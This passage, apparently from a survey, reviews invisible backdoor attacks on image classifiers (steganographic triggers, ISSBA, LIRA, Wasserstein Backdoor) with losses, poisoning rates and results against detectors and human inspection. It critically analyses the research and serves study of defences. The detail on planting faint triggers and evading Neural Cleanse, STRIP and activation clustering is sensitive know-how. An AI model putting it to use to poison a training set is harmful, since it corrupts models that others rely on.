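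An attacker who gives up control of training also faces defences that Nguyen and Tran could ignore. Huang and colleagues designed one for a victim who trains on untrusted data, so a customer who receives a finished model can't use it. The defence first trains most of the network without any labels, so the network can't connect the warp with the target. It then trains the final layer on all the labels, discards the half of the labels that fit worst but keeps their images as unlabelled data, and fine-tunes the whole network. On CIFAR-10, this cut WaNet's success rate from 98.64% to 0.39% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.29% to 91.20%.

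## Hiding a message in each image

Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocuous, such as a line of text inside a photograph. People see an ordinary picture, but a program can find the message. An attacker who wants a faint trigger likewise needs a change to the image that people don't notice but the classifier can detect.

### Writing text into the last bits

Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, began with a standard method called least-significant-bit substitution. A computer stores each brightness value as eight binary digits, or bits, so 134 is 10000110. Flipping the last bit changes the brightness by only one level, so an attacker can overwrite that bit with one bit of a message. Writing a 1 gives 10000111, which is 135, and writing a 0 leaves 134 unchanged. Each colour pixel has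 three brightness values, and hiding the letter "A", which is 01000001 in ASCII, takes eight.

Their message was the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, which is 500 characters, or 4,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 brightness values, so the text fills the last bit of every value and then continues in the second-to-last bits, starting again from the beginning of the image. No value can change by more than 3 levels, and most can change by only 1, whereas Chen and colleagues' faintest cartoon changed values by up to 5.

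This is a universal trigger, because every image hides the same text. The residual still varies from image to image, since many of the bits that encode the text already have the right value. The network learned longer texts more easily, taking 300 passes through the data for a 200-character text and 11 for a 600-character text.

The attacker in this paper takes a clean model that is already trained and retrains it on images from one source class, adding the trigger and labelling them as one target class. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 4% of the source class, or about 200 images, gave a success rate of 96.6%. On German road signs, the attacker had to poison 22% of the source class to reach 95.11%. Among the 90 pairs of handwritten digits, the success rate was lowest, at 68.22%, for 2s relabelled as 6s.

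The researchers also checked whether the wrong labels alone could explain the results. For three pairs of road-sign classes, they changed the labels without hiding any text, and the success rate was at most 2.05%. With the text, it was at least 92.59%.

### Computing a pattern and shrinking it

Their second method computes a trigger instead of choosing one. The attacker picks a neuron in the second-to-last layer of a clean model, the one with the largest weight towards the target label. Starting from random noise v₀, a program then adjusts the noise v to make this sum small:

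θ · |a(v) − 10·a(v₀)| + λ · size(v)

Here a(v) is the neuron's activity when the model receives v as input. The first term pushes that activity towards ten times its starting level, and the second penalises large patterns. The two terms conflict, so the program mainly adjusts the neuron's activity for the first 2,000 steps, then reduces θ to let the pattern shrink. The attacker adds the resulting pattern to training images and retrains the model.

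Li, Xue and colleagues measured the trigger's size in three ways: the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values, the number of altered pixels, and the largest change to any value. Limiting the number of altered pixels produced a trigger made of a few conspicuous pixels, which a network could learn in a few passes through the data. Limiting the first measure produced a fainter, more spread-out pattern that took more than ten passes to learn.

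Although these patterns were faint, Neural Cleanse flagged the correct target label for all three versions when the pattern worked on images of every class. When the attack covered only one source class, it flagged other labels, which might still have warned a cautious buyer. It flagged no labels when the researchers planted a separate trigger for each of the 43 road-sign classes. As with Salem and colleagues' models, the number of infected labels probably explains this last result better than the triggers themselves.

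### An encoder and a decoder

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) replaced the fixed rule for writing bits with a neural network that writes the message differently in each image. The paper appeared at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, in 2021, and later researchers usually call the attack ISSBA.

The network design comes from *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019), which was designed to hide web links in printed photographs. An encoder network receives a picture and a 100-bit message, and computes a residual to add to the picture. A decoder network tries to recover the message from the altered picture. During training, the program distorts the altered picture with blur, noise, tilting, colour shifts and JPEG compression before passing it to the decoder. In controlled tests with printers, screens and cameras, the decoder recovered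 an average of 98.7% of the bits from 1,890 photographs.

ISSBA trains its encoder and decoder together on clean images, with a loss made up of four terms:

L = 2.0·L_residual + 1.5·L_perceptual + 0.5·L_critic + 1.5·L_message

- L_residual grows with the squared size of the residual.
- L_perceptual compares the clean and altered pictures using the internal features of another trained network, as an estimate of how different they look to people.
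- L_critic comes from a third network that learns to distinguish altered pictures from clean ones, and it penalises the encoder when the difference is easy to detect.
- L_message measures the decoder's errors. For each bit, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to the correct value.

The first three terms favour an encoder that changes nothing. The decoder could then do no better than give each bit a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Giving the correct bit a probability of 0.99 reduces the loss to about 0.01. The encoder therefore has to produce a residual that is faint but that the decoder can still read.

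The encoder receives the picture as well as the message, so it can put the changes where they are hardest to see. Tancik and colleagues found that the residual was often very subtle in fine textures but sometimes visible in large smooth areas.

### From hidden string to target label

To poison a dataset, the attacker chooses a string, such as the name of the target class, and uses the trained encoder, without the decoder, to write it into some of the training images. The attacker gives these images the target label and hands over the dataset. The victim then trains a classifier as usual. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker writes the same string into a new image in the same way.

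The classifier learns to associate a certain kind of noise with the target label, without receiving the string as text. The noise varies between images but must have something in common, since the decoder can read the same string from all of them.

The classifier may not learn to recognize the string, though. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), which uses a similar method, describes the attacker's secret key as the generator together with the string. But if every poisoned image contains the same string, a classifier could fit the training data just as well by responding to any noise from the generator, and the generator alone might then be the key.

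Li, Li and colleagues tested ISSBA on 200 ImageNet classes, with 100,000 training images, and on 100 people from the MS-Celeb-1M face dataset, with about 30,000. They poisoned 10% of the whole training set in each case:

| | ImageNet | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, unpoisoned model | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Clean accuracy, ISSBA | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Attack success | 99.5% | 100% |
| Attack success, trigger made for another image | 23.3% | 98.1% |
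| Attack success, encoder trained on the other dataset | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Poisoning 2% of the training set was enough for a success rate above 95% on both datasets.

### What the attacker doesn't need to control

Nguyen and Tran designed both their visible input-aware trigger and WaNet's faint, fixed warp for an attacker who controls training. ISSBA's trigger is both faint and input-aware, but the attacker changes only training images and their labels. The attacker finishes the encoder before the victim starts training. A faint, input-aware trigger therefore doesn't require control of the victim's training or LIRA's joint training of trigger and model.

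*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classifies 20 attacks, six of which change each image differently. ISSBA is the only one of those six in the data-only group, since the other five, including WaNet, are in the training-control group.

ISSBA's noise looks faint, but it can change individual pixels a lot. The largest change in an image averaged 83 levels on ImageNet and 91 on faces, compared with about 23 for a patch blended in at α = 0.1. The researchers still judged that the ISSBA images looked natural, while the patch was obvious on dark backgrounds.

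The wrong labels are much easier to find. Each ImageNet class in the experiment had 500 training images, and poisoning 10% of the set moved about 10,000 images into the target class. About 95% of the images with that label were then wrong, and the class was more than 20 times as large as any other. Even with 2% poisoning, about 80% would be wrong. A reviewer could spot the problem by counting the images in each class.

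### Does one image's trigger work on another?

For the fourth row of the table, Li, Li and colleagues added the residual from one test image to a different one. This succeeded on 23.3% of ImageNet images, well above the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes, and on 98.1% of face images. They suggested that the triggers carried over between faces because most faces have similar features.

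ISSBA's triggers therefore differ from image to image, but a trigger made for one image can sometimes work on another. The standard ISSBA training set has none of the cross-trigger examples that Nguyen and Tran used, although an attacker who controls only the training data could add some.

The face result also weakens the paper's argument that STRIP and Neural Cleanse fail because ISSBA has no universal trigger. On faces, almost any trigger worked on any image, yet STRIP was still less effective against ISSBA than against the patches. This may be partly because ISSBA's triggers are faint, since overlaying another picture can mask weak noise. Li, Xue and colleagues had given that explanation for their own triggers.

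### Does the generator carry over to new tasks?

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, criticised earlier input-aware attacks because some triggers also work on other images and some generators don't transfer to new models or tasks. They say in their introduction that ISSBA has the second problem, but in their comparison table they list its generator as transferable and its triggers as not exclusive to one image.

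The ISSBA results support the table. An encoder trained on ImageNet photographs produced working triggers for faces, and vice versa. The backdoor also responded to at least 99.9% of triggered images made from random noise. The criticism about exclusivity is fair for faces but much less so for ImageNet. Wang, Xue and colleagues didn't test ISSBA themselves, so they added no new evidence on either point.

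*IsBad*, an alternative published by IEEE in 2025, first marks an image visibly, for example by colouring all its edges dark red. A denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove such marks, then restores the picture. The restored picture looks normal to people but differs slightly from the original, and this difference is the trigger. As in ISSBA, the attacker supplies only data.

With 10% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on at least 99.8% of images from ImageNet and MS-Celeb-1M. Triggers made for a different image succeeded at most 0.24% of the time on ImageNet and 1.52% on MS-Celeb-1M. Autoencoders trained on one dataset also worked on the other, with success rates of at least 99.85%. These results suggest that an attacker who can only poison the training data can use an autoencoder trained on a different dataset to make triggers that rarely work on other images.

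The exclusivity may arise because an autoencoder usually loses some fine detail. The residual would then partly consist of the detail missing from one particular picture, and adding it to a different picture wouldn't make that picture look as if it had been through the autoencoder. The classifier may have learned to recognise pictures that had been through the autoencoder, with or without marked edges. Passing unmarked pictures through the autoencoder would test this.

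### The cost of varying the trigger

The wrong labels remain a problem for both attacks. In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to do without them. They used 100 ImageNet classes and added the ISSBA trigger to 80% of the target class's images, keeping the correct labels. The attack succeeded on only 0.90% of images, no better than chance.

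Correct labels also limit how many images an attacker can poison. Here, 80% of the class was 400 images, or 0.8% of the training set, whereas the original experiments poisoned 2% to 10%. The failure may therefore be partly due to the smaller number of poisoned images.

To isolate the effect of varying the trigger, Zhu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added the noise ISSBA had made for one image to every poisoned image. They tested three such noise patterns. All three universal triggers had higher success rates than the normal, varying triggers at every poisoning rate tested, and the gap was more than 30 percentage points at low rates such as 1%. An attacker who varies the trigger to evade detection may therefore have to poison more images or use stronger noise.

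One proposed trigger changes something that people accept as part of the picture, such as a person's hairstyle. An image-editing network gives some of the target person's photographs the chosen hairstyle, and the labels stay correct. Because such a change doesn't look like tampering, it can be large enough for the classifier to learn.

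## LIRA: learning the trigger and the model together

LIRA hides its trigger by making the change tiny, at little more than one brightness level out of 255, whereas an edited hairstyle escapes notice because it looks like part of the picture. The attacker trains the classifier together with the network that generates the triggers, so that it learns to respond to such a faint change. Doan, Lao, Zhao and Li presented the attack at ICCV in 2021, and its name is short for "learnable, imperceptible and robust backdoor attack". Wizwand's *backdoor removal* leaderboard lists an unrelated method with the same name, which removes backdoors from language models.

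As in WaNet, the attacker controls training and hands over a finished model, but keeps the generator and uses it later to add triggers to images.

### The trigger and its limit

LIRA's injection function adds a pattern g(x) that the generator computes from the image:

B(x) = x + g(x), with every value of g(x) between −ε and ε

The limit ε applies to every brightness value in the image, and Doan and colleagues set it to 0.005 in their main experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 1.3 levels on the 0–255 scale. Chen and colleagues' faintest cartoon changed values by up to 5 levels, and ISSBA's largest change per image averaged at least 83 levels. Doan and colleagues had to amplify LIRA's residual 500 times to make it visible in print.

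In *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues describe two generators. They used a small encoder and decoder for handwritten digits and a U-Net, which adds connections that carry fine detail directly from the encoder to the decoder, for the other datasets. The choice made little difference to the results. The digit generator ends in a tanh function, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, so multiplying it by ε keeps the noise within the limit. Because the generator can't exceed the limit, LIRA's training loss needs no terms to keep the noise faint, whereas ISSBA's needed three.

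A network can learn such a faint trigger partly because the trigger covers the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, and changing each of them by 1.3 levels adds up to about 3,900 levels. A white 3-by-3 patch on a mid-grey background changes only 27 values by about 127 levels each, a total of about 3,400. The network can add up thousands of tiny changes if they follow a pattern it has learned.

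### A problem inside a problem

Doan and colleagues wrote the attack as two linked problems. The outer one is to find the classifier f that makes this sum as small as possible over all the training images:

0.5 · loss(y, f(x)) + 0.5 · loss(c(y), f(B*(x)))

The first term is low when the classifier labels clean images correctly, and the second is low when the classifier gives triggered images the target label. For each candidate classifier f, the solution to the inner problem is B*, the generator that makes loss(c(y), f(B(x))) smallest within the limit ε.

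The equal weights weren't critical. A larger weight on clean images made clean accuracy rise sooner, and a larger weight on triggered images did the same for attack success, but each ended up at about the same level regardless of the weights.

As written, the two-level problem has the same solution as minimising the whole sum over both networks at once, because the generator doesn't affect the clean-image term and both levels minimise the triggered-image term. The two-level form is mainly useful as a guide to training, because it suggests improving the generator against a classifier that is about to change.

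### Training with a delayed copy

The first stage of training uses two copies of the generator. The current copy makes the triggers that the classifier learns from, while the program improves a draft copy in the background. For each batch of 128 images, the program takes three steps:

1. It makes a trial update to the classifier, using the clean images and the same images with triggers from the draft generator.
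2. It adjusts the draft generator so that the trial classifier is more likely to give its triggered images the target label, then discards the trial classifier.
3. It updates the real classifier, using the clean images and the same images with triggers from the current generator.

The program replaces the current generator with the draft after each full pass through the training data (391 batches on CIFAR-10), for 50 passes. In the second stage, it freezes the generator and trains only the classifier for the remaining 950 of the 1,000 passes listed in the supplement.

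In LIRA, every training image appears both with and without a trigger, whereas WaNet puts the trigger on 10% of the images. The attacker can do this because nobody else sees the training data.

Doan and colleagues compared this training to that of a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator makes fake images and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. The two have opposite goals, and training alternates between them. Training can fail if one network becomes much better at its task than the other.

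The comparison with a GAN is loose, because LIRA's two networks are both trained to get triggered images classified as the target label. Doan and colleagues described each generator update as adding "more difficult" examples to the classifier's training, but the update lowers the trial classifier's loss on those examples. As in a GAN, each network trains while the other keeps changing. If the triggers change after every batch, the classifier has to keep adjusting to them, which can make it worse on clean images. The triggered-image loss may also fall almost to zero while clean accuracy is still poor. Doan and colleagues reported that progress on clean images could then slow down or stall.

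The delayed copy gives the classifier a whole pass through the data to learn one set of triggers before they change. This was enough for handwritten digits, but on the other datasets the classifier still didn't reach the clean accuracy of an ordinary model. Doan and colleagues pointed out that even an ordinary classifier needs several hundred passes on those datasets, compared with two or three for the digits. They therefore added the second stage, which freezes the generator so that the classifier can learn the trigger as it would a hand-designed one.

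### Was it the first?

Doan and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, LIRA was the first work to learn both the trigger function and the poisoned classifier. But two attacks from 2020, one by Salem and colleagues and one by Nguyen and Tran, had already trained a generator together with the classifier. Of the two, the LIRA paper cites only the one by Salem and colleagues.

In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019) had also optimised a trigger and a model together. They improved an attack called TrojanNN, which first computes a trigger that strongly activates certain neurons and then retrains the model to respond to it. The retraining can change which neurons the trigger activates, so the trigger may no longer suit the model. Pang and colleagues alternated between adjusting the trigger and the model. Their loss penalised large or opaque triggers and any drop in clean accuracy.

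This made the trigger much more effective at the same visibility. On German road signs, with a square trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, the success rate was 39 percentage points higher than TrojanNN's.

They also tested why a small change to the image and a small change to the model work so well together. In one experiment on photographs of skin lesions, they tried to get individual images misclassified. Changing only the image, by a fifth as much as an ordinary adversarial attack needed, gave an average confidence of about 0.25 in the target label. Changing only the model, with a fifth of the accuracy loss that a model-only attack had caused, gave about 0.4. Making both changes raised the confidence above 0.8. LIRA uses the same effect, since the classifier's training makes up for the faintness of the trigger.

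LIRA was the first to put a strict limit on the image change made by a generator that computes a different pattern for each image. Pang and colleagues' formula for attacking individual images already had two levels and such a limit, but they optimised the pattern directly instead of training a generator. Salem and colleagues' generator didn't receive the image, and Nguyen and Tran's made visible patterns.

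### Results against WaNet

Doan and colleagues trained WaNet and LIRA on four datasets. The largest, Tiny ImageNet, has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, with 500 training images per class.

| Dataset | Attack type | WaNet: clean | WaNet: attack | LIRA: clean | LIRA: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | All-to-one | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one | 94% | 99% | 94% | 100% |
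| German road signs | All-to-one | 99% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | All-to-one | 57% | 99% | 58% | 100% |
| MNIST | All-to-all | 99% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-all | 94% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| German road signs | All-to-all | 99% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | All-to-all | 58% | 58% | 58% | 59% |

The paper rounds to whole percentages, so "100%" could be anything from 99.5% up. In the all-to-one attacks, LIRA beats WaNet by only one or two points, because WaNet was already close to the maximum. The largest gain is four points, on MNIST in the all-to-all attack.

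Clean accuracy limits all-to-all success, as it did for WaNet on the face dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy was only 58%, and an ordinary classifier reached 57%, so the 59% attack success there isn't a sign of a weak trigger.

LIRA's advantage over WaNet is its fainter trigger. In Doan and colleagues' inspection test, covered in the next section, people sorted 50.4% of LIRA's images wrongly, which is no better than guessing.

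### Saving the image

An ordinary image file can store only whole brightness levels, but LIRA's generator isn't restricted to them, so saving a triggered image rounds the changes. Here is an example with four pixels that all have a brightness of 100:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change at ε = 0.005 | +1.20 | −0.70 | +0.40 | −1.25 |
| Saved value | 101 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
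| Same pattern at ε = 0.001 | +0.24 | −0.14 | +0.08 | −0.25 |
| Saved value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At ε = 0.005, rounding removes any change smaller than half a level and makes every other change exactly one level. At ε = 0.001, the largest possible change is 0.26 of a level, so rounding removes the whole trigger. The saved image is identical to the clean one, so no classifier can label the two differently.

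Doan and colleagues nevertheless reported no significant difference in performance for values of ε from 0.001 to 0.1. In the supplement, they described the attack as nearly optimal at 0.002. The table shows what these limits would mean for a saved image if pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| ε | Largest change before saving | Largest change after saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 levels | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.51 levels | 1 |
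| 0.005 | 1.28 levels | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 levels | 3 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 levels | about 25 |

At a limit of 0.002, a change survives rounding only if its size is within about 2% of that limit. The results at the two smallest values therefore probably come from passing the generator's unrounded output straight to the classifier. An attacker with direct access to the model's input could do this, but one who has to upload an ordinary image file could not.

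The calculation depends on the pixel scale, which neither the paper nor the supplement states. The paper describes the residuals as between 1/1000 and 1/200 of the inputs, which fits a scale from 0 to 1. Many training programs instead use a scale from −1 to 1. On that scale, ε = 0.005 would be only 0.64 of a level, and rounding would remove more of the trigger.

The example commands in *Implementations of Backdoor Attacks*, on Doan's GitHub account (khoadoan106), use ε = 0.1 to train the generator and a separate limit of 0.01 for the second stage. Both are larger than the paper's 0.005. With these values, the generator would learn its pattern at a strength of about 25 levels, and the classifier would then learn to respond to a version one-tenth as strong. BackdoorBench's *attack.LIRA* also has separate limits for training and testing.

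Neither the paper nor the supplement reports a test on saved and reloaded images. At ε = 0.005, the attack could well survive saving and reloading, since networks learned Li, Xue and colleagues' hidden text even though it changed most brightness values by at most one level. An attacker could also round the triggered images during the second stage, so that the classifier learns from the same whole-number values that a file would contain.

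*L-RED* (2020), which proposed a way to detect faint backdoors, shows that researchers could easily have accounted for rounding at the time. Its CIFAR-10 experiments allowed only pixel values that an 8-bit file can store. One of its triggers changed one pixel in every 2-by-2 block by two levels, which saving the image doesn't remove.

JPEG compression is a harder test than rounding. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) points out that researchers still design and test most backdoor attacks on uncompressed images, and that a trigger may stop working once the image has been compressed. Photographing the image would probably be an even harder test for LIRA, since sensor noise and changes in lighting can easily exceed one level. WaNet's warp survived a phone photograph of a screen, but Doan and colleagues reported no such test for LIRA.

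### Tests against detection

Neural Cleanse flags a model as backdoored when its anomaly index is above 2. LIRA passed on all four datasets with indexes below 2, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 its index was even lower than the clean model's. The paper states the rule backwards, with an index below 2 indicating a backdoor, but its results make sense only with the correct rule.

Doan and colleagues found this impressive because LIRA adds a pattern to the image, as patch attacks do. Faintness alone wouldn't have protected it, because Neural Cleanse can represent a faint fixed pattern with a mask of very small values. To move a mid-grey pixel by 0.005 towards black or white, the mask needs a value of only 0.01, which adds up to about 10 over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. That total is smaller than those of the patches that led Neural Cleanse to detect Wang and colleagues' BadNets-style models.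 Either LIRA's triggers vary too much for one such pattern to work on every image, or the search failed to find it.

Doan and colleagues say that LIRA's patterns vary from image to image. However, LIRA's training has neither the diversity loss nor the cross-trigger examples of the input-aware attack. When Nguyen and Tran removed the diversity loss from that attack, their generator produced the same pattern for every image. Doan and colleagues didn't test whether a trigger made for one image also works on another.

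That leaves two explanations for the STRIP results, in which triggered images had about the same entropy as clean ones. Doan and colleagues suggested that overlaying another picture breaks the match between the trigger and the image. An equal blend also halves the trigger, to about 0.6 of a level, which may be too faint for the classifier to detect under a second picture. A test with exchanged triggers would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

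Fine-Pruning couldn't remove the backdoor without destroying clean accuracy. Spectral signatures didn't separate 500 triggered images from 5,000 clean ones on any of the three datasets.

The Grad-CAM heat maps of clean and triggered images were almost identical. Doan and colleagues argued that such a small change to the image barely changes the internal features from which Grad-CAM computes its map. Their next paper showed that the difference can be large in the layer just before the output.

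### Hiding the trigger in the features too

Later in 2021, three of the four researchers, Doan, Lao and Li, presented a sequel called Wasserstein Backdoor at NeurIPS. In *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, they set out to hide the trigger from defenders who examine the model's internal features as well as the image.

One such defence, activation clustering, collects the features of all images given the same label and splits them into two groups. If the model has a backdoor, one group may contain real airplanes and the other triggered images of other things. When Doan and colleagues trained a LIRA-like attack for comparison, the triggered images formed clearly separate groups.

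The new attack keeps the formula x + g(x), with ε raised to 0.01, and adds a term to the generator's loss that measures the Wasserstein distance between the features of triggered and clean images. For single numbers, this distance can be computed by sorting both lists and comparing them in order. If three clean images have feature values of 1, 2 and 4 and three triggered ones have 5, 7 and 8, the differences are 4, 5 and 4. The distance is the square root of the average of their squares, about 4.4.

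The layer before the output has 512 values for each image rather than a single number. The usual shortcut is to project them onto random directions, compute the distance along each one, and combine the results, which can take 1,000 to 10,000 directions. Doan and colleagues used only the directions that the classifier uses to compute its class scores. There is one per class, so CIFAR-10 has ten.

The extra term appears in the generator's loss but not in the classifier's, so the two problems no longer reduce to one as they did in LIRA.

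Attack success stayed close to LIRA's. It was 99% or higher in all four all-to-one attacks, and the largest loss was three points, on MNIST in the all-to-all attack. In the supplement, Doan and colleagues compared the feature distances between clean and triggered images that received the same label. The "clean" column gives the distance between two random sets of clean images:

| Dataset | Attack type | Clean | WaNet | LIRA | Wasserstein Backdoor |
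|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | All-to-one | 0.010 | 0.351 | 0.325 | 0.045 |
| MNIST | All-to-all | 0.006 | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one | 0.027 | 0.253 | 0.261 | 0.084 |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-all | 0.027 | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.125 |

LIRA's trigger is much fainter than WaNet's warp, but it changed the features about as much. This makes sense because both attacks have to move an image's features far enough to change its predicted label. LIRA passed the spectral-signature test despite this large change, so passing that test doesn't mean that clean and triggered images have similar features.

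Wasserstein Backdoor reduced the distance greatly, but on CIFAR-10 the distance was still three to five times that between two sets of clean images. Since the attack trained the generator to reduce this kind of distance, activation clustering is a more independent test. Doan and colleagues scored the clustering with an index that is 1 when the two groups perfectly separate clean from triggered images, and close to 0 when the split is no better than random. With one type of network on CIFAR-10, BadNets scored 0.979 and Wasserstein Backdoor 0.038. Wasserstein Backdoor's highest score was 0.101, on road signs with another type of network.

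Doan and colleagues also gave a proof that their distance is zero only when the two sets of features have the same distribution. This can't be true in general with ten directions and 512 features, because features can differ in ways that leave all ten class scores unchanged, and the distance doesn't capture those differences. Training therefore doesn't directly push the generator to remove them, and a defender who looks along other directions might still find the triggered images.

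## Can people see the triggers? Inspection tests and similarity scores

Most researchers who called their triggers invisible had only looked at their own example images. A few groups have asked other people to inspect the images, and many more have computed scores that estimate how similar a triggered image is to the clean original.

### Sorting road signs

Several later papers reused the test that Nguyen and Tran ran for WaNet. For each of five triggers, Nguyen and Tran picked 25 German road signs at random, made a triggered copy of each and mixed the copies with the originals. Forty people then sorted the 50 images into genuine and tampered, which gave 2,000 answers per trigger. Nguyen and Tran told them beforehand how each attack works and what to look for.

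One of the five was Refool, whose simulated reflections are meant to look as if someone had photographed the sign through a window.

Doan and colleagues later repeated the test for LIRA, again with 40 people and 25 road signs. The table gives the fooling rates, or the shares of images that people sorted wrongly. The last column gives a measure of sensitivity calculated from the first two rates.

| Trigger | Triggered images | Clean images | All images | Sensitivity d′ |
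|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 2.9 |
| Blended | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% | 3.5 |
| SIG | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| Refool | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% | 3.1 |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% | 1.2 |
| LIRA | 60.8% | 40.0% | 50.4% | 0.0 |

Half of the images are triggered, so guessing gives a fooling rate of 50% over all images.

### Separating eyesight from caution

The fooling rate on triggered images depends both on how well people see the trigger and on how readily they call an image tampered. Someone who calls every image genuine without looking gets all the triggered images wrong and all the clean ones right.

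The sensitivity measure d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from psychology, separates how well viewers can tell triggered images from clean ones from how readily they call any image tampered. It assumes that every image looks suspicious to some degree, and that this degree follows a bell curve across images. If people can see the trigger, the curve for triggered images is centered at a higher level of suspicion than the curve for clean ones. The value of d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. A cautious viewer calls images tampered at a lower level of suspicion than a trusting one does, but this doesn't change the distance between the curves.

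d′ = z(share of triggered images called tampered) − z(share of clean images called tampered)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For WaNet, people called 61.4% of the triggered images and 17.4% of the clean ones tampered. Sensitivity is the difference between the z values of these two percentages, 0.29 − (−0.94), or about 1.2. People with this sensitivity would pick out the triggered image about 81% of the time when given one triggered and one clean image. For the blended trigger, sensitivity is 3.5, which corresponds to being right about 99% of the time.

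For LIRA, people called 60.8% of the triggered images genuine and 60.0% of the clean ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. The 60.8% is above the 50% expected by chance because people tended to answer "genuine" for both kinds of image.

WaNet's trigger was harder to see than the older ones, but people could still detect it. Participants accepted 82.6% of the clean images as genuine, but only 38.6% of the triggered ones. If they had been unable to see the warp, the two rates would have been about the same. Nguyen and Tran wrote that 38.6% was not far from the 50% of random selection, and concluded that people cannot detect the triggered images. Their results don't support that conclusion.

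The warped signs that people caught most often included a round sign that was no longer quite round and one whose right edge curved slightly. Nguyen and Tran pointed out that real signs can have such flaws, though few in this dataset do.

A trigger that people can detect in a test may still get past them in practice, where triggered images are rare. If a guard with the same error rates as the people in the test checked 1,000 images, 10 of which carried the WaNet trigger, the guard would catch about 6 of the 10 and wrongly stop about 172 clean images.

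### What the road-sign test leaves open

Nguyen and Tran don't give the blend ratio they used for the blended trigger. Chen and colleagues used ratios from 0.02 to 0.5, and images at the two extremes look very different. Since people missed only 1.4% of the blended images, the ratio was probably high. We therefore can't tell from this result whether people would notice a cartoon blended in at 0.02.

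Refool's result depends heavily on the briefing, because people who know that reflections are the trigger will look for them. The participants missed only 2.3% of the triggered images, but they also rejected 13.1% of the clean ones, perhaps because some real signs had glare on them. Someone without the briefing might see the same reflection and not find it suspicious. The test measures whether people can find a trigger they know about, which is a harder standard for an attacker to meet than not arousing suspicion.

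The images were also tiny. The classifiers took signs of 32 by 32 pixels, and Nguyen and Tran don't say how large the signs appeared to the participants. Display size can affect whether people notice a trigger. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) warned that the trigger in their own attack may seem invisible in print just because the picture is too small, and they added enlarged versions to their paper.

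However, mixing the originals with their triggered copies made the task easier than a real inspection, because a participant who noticed two versions of the same sign could compare them.

The 2,000 answers aren't independent either. The 1,000 about triggered images came from 40 people looking at the same 25 pictures. If those answers were independent, the margin of error on WaNet's 38.6% would be about 3 points. The true margin is wider because many participants can notice the same visibly bent sign.

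Another problem with comparing LIRA to the other attacks is that Doan and colleagues probably took the four rival triggers' fooling rates from Nguyen and Tran's earlier paper. All 12 rates match to the decimal, and two separate groups of 40 people would almost never produce identical figures. LIRA's participants may therefore never have seen an obvious trigger, and people clicking at random would also have scored about 50%. The result is still believable, because LIRA changes each pixel by little more than one brightness level.

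### Dogs, hidden messages and a harness

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, ran a similar test on larger photographs (224 by 224 pixels). For each attack, 40 people each sorted 10 triggered and 10 clean images, giving 800 answers. The attacks included ISSBA, which hides messages in images.

| Trigger | Triggered images | Clean images | All images | Sensitivity d′ |
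|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 4.2 |
| SIG | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.6 |
| ISSBA | 33.75% | 34.75% | 34.3% | 0.8 |
| WaNet | 42.3% | 28.5% | 35.4% | 0.8 |
| Added harness | 58.5% | 44.0% | 51.3% | −0.1 |

People flagged about two-thirds of the images with ISSBA's hidden message, but also about a third of the clean ones, so the message was hard to see but not invisible. People's sensitivity to WaNet's warp fell from 1.2 on road signs to 0.8 here. The subject may explain some of the drop, since a slight bend shows up on a circle or a straight edge but not in a dog's fur. The same shift in pixels is also a smaller fraction of a larger picture.

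The last trigger, Wang and colleagues' own, is plainly visible. An image-editing network adds a harness to a dog or a red flower beside it, and a second model filters out edits that look wrong. They argue that nobody in a real attack compares the triggered picture with its original, so a trigger only has to fit the scene.

For the harness, they changed the question and asked people to tell edited images from real photographs with a harness in them. People did no better than guessing, which shows that the edits looked real. This is a different kind of concealment from LIRA's, so the two fooling rates near 50% don't measure the same thing.

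An attacker who doesn't need to keep the trigger faint can make it strong enough to work even after the image is degraded. When Wang and colleagues printed dog pictures containing triggers and photographed the prints, the red flower trigger still worked on 97.62% of the photographs, while ISSBA's message worked on none.

### One image in five

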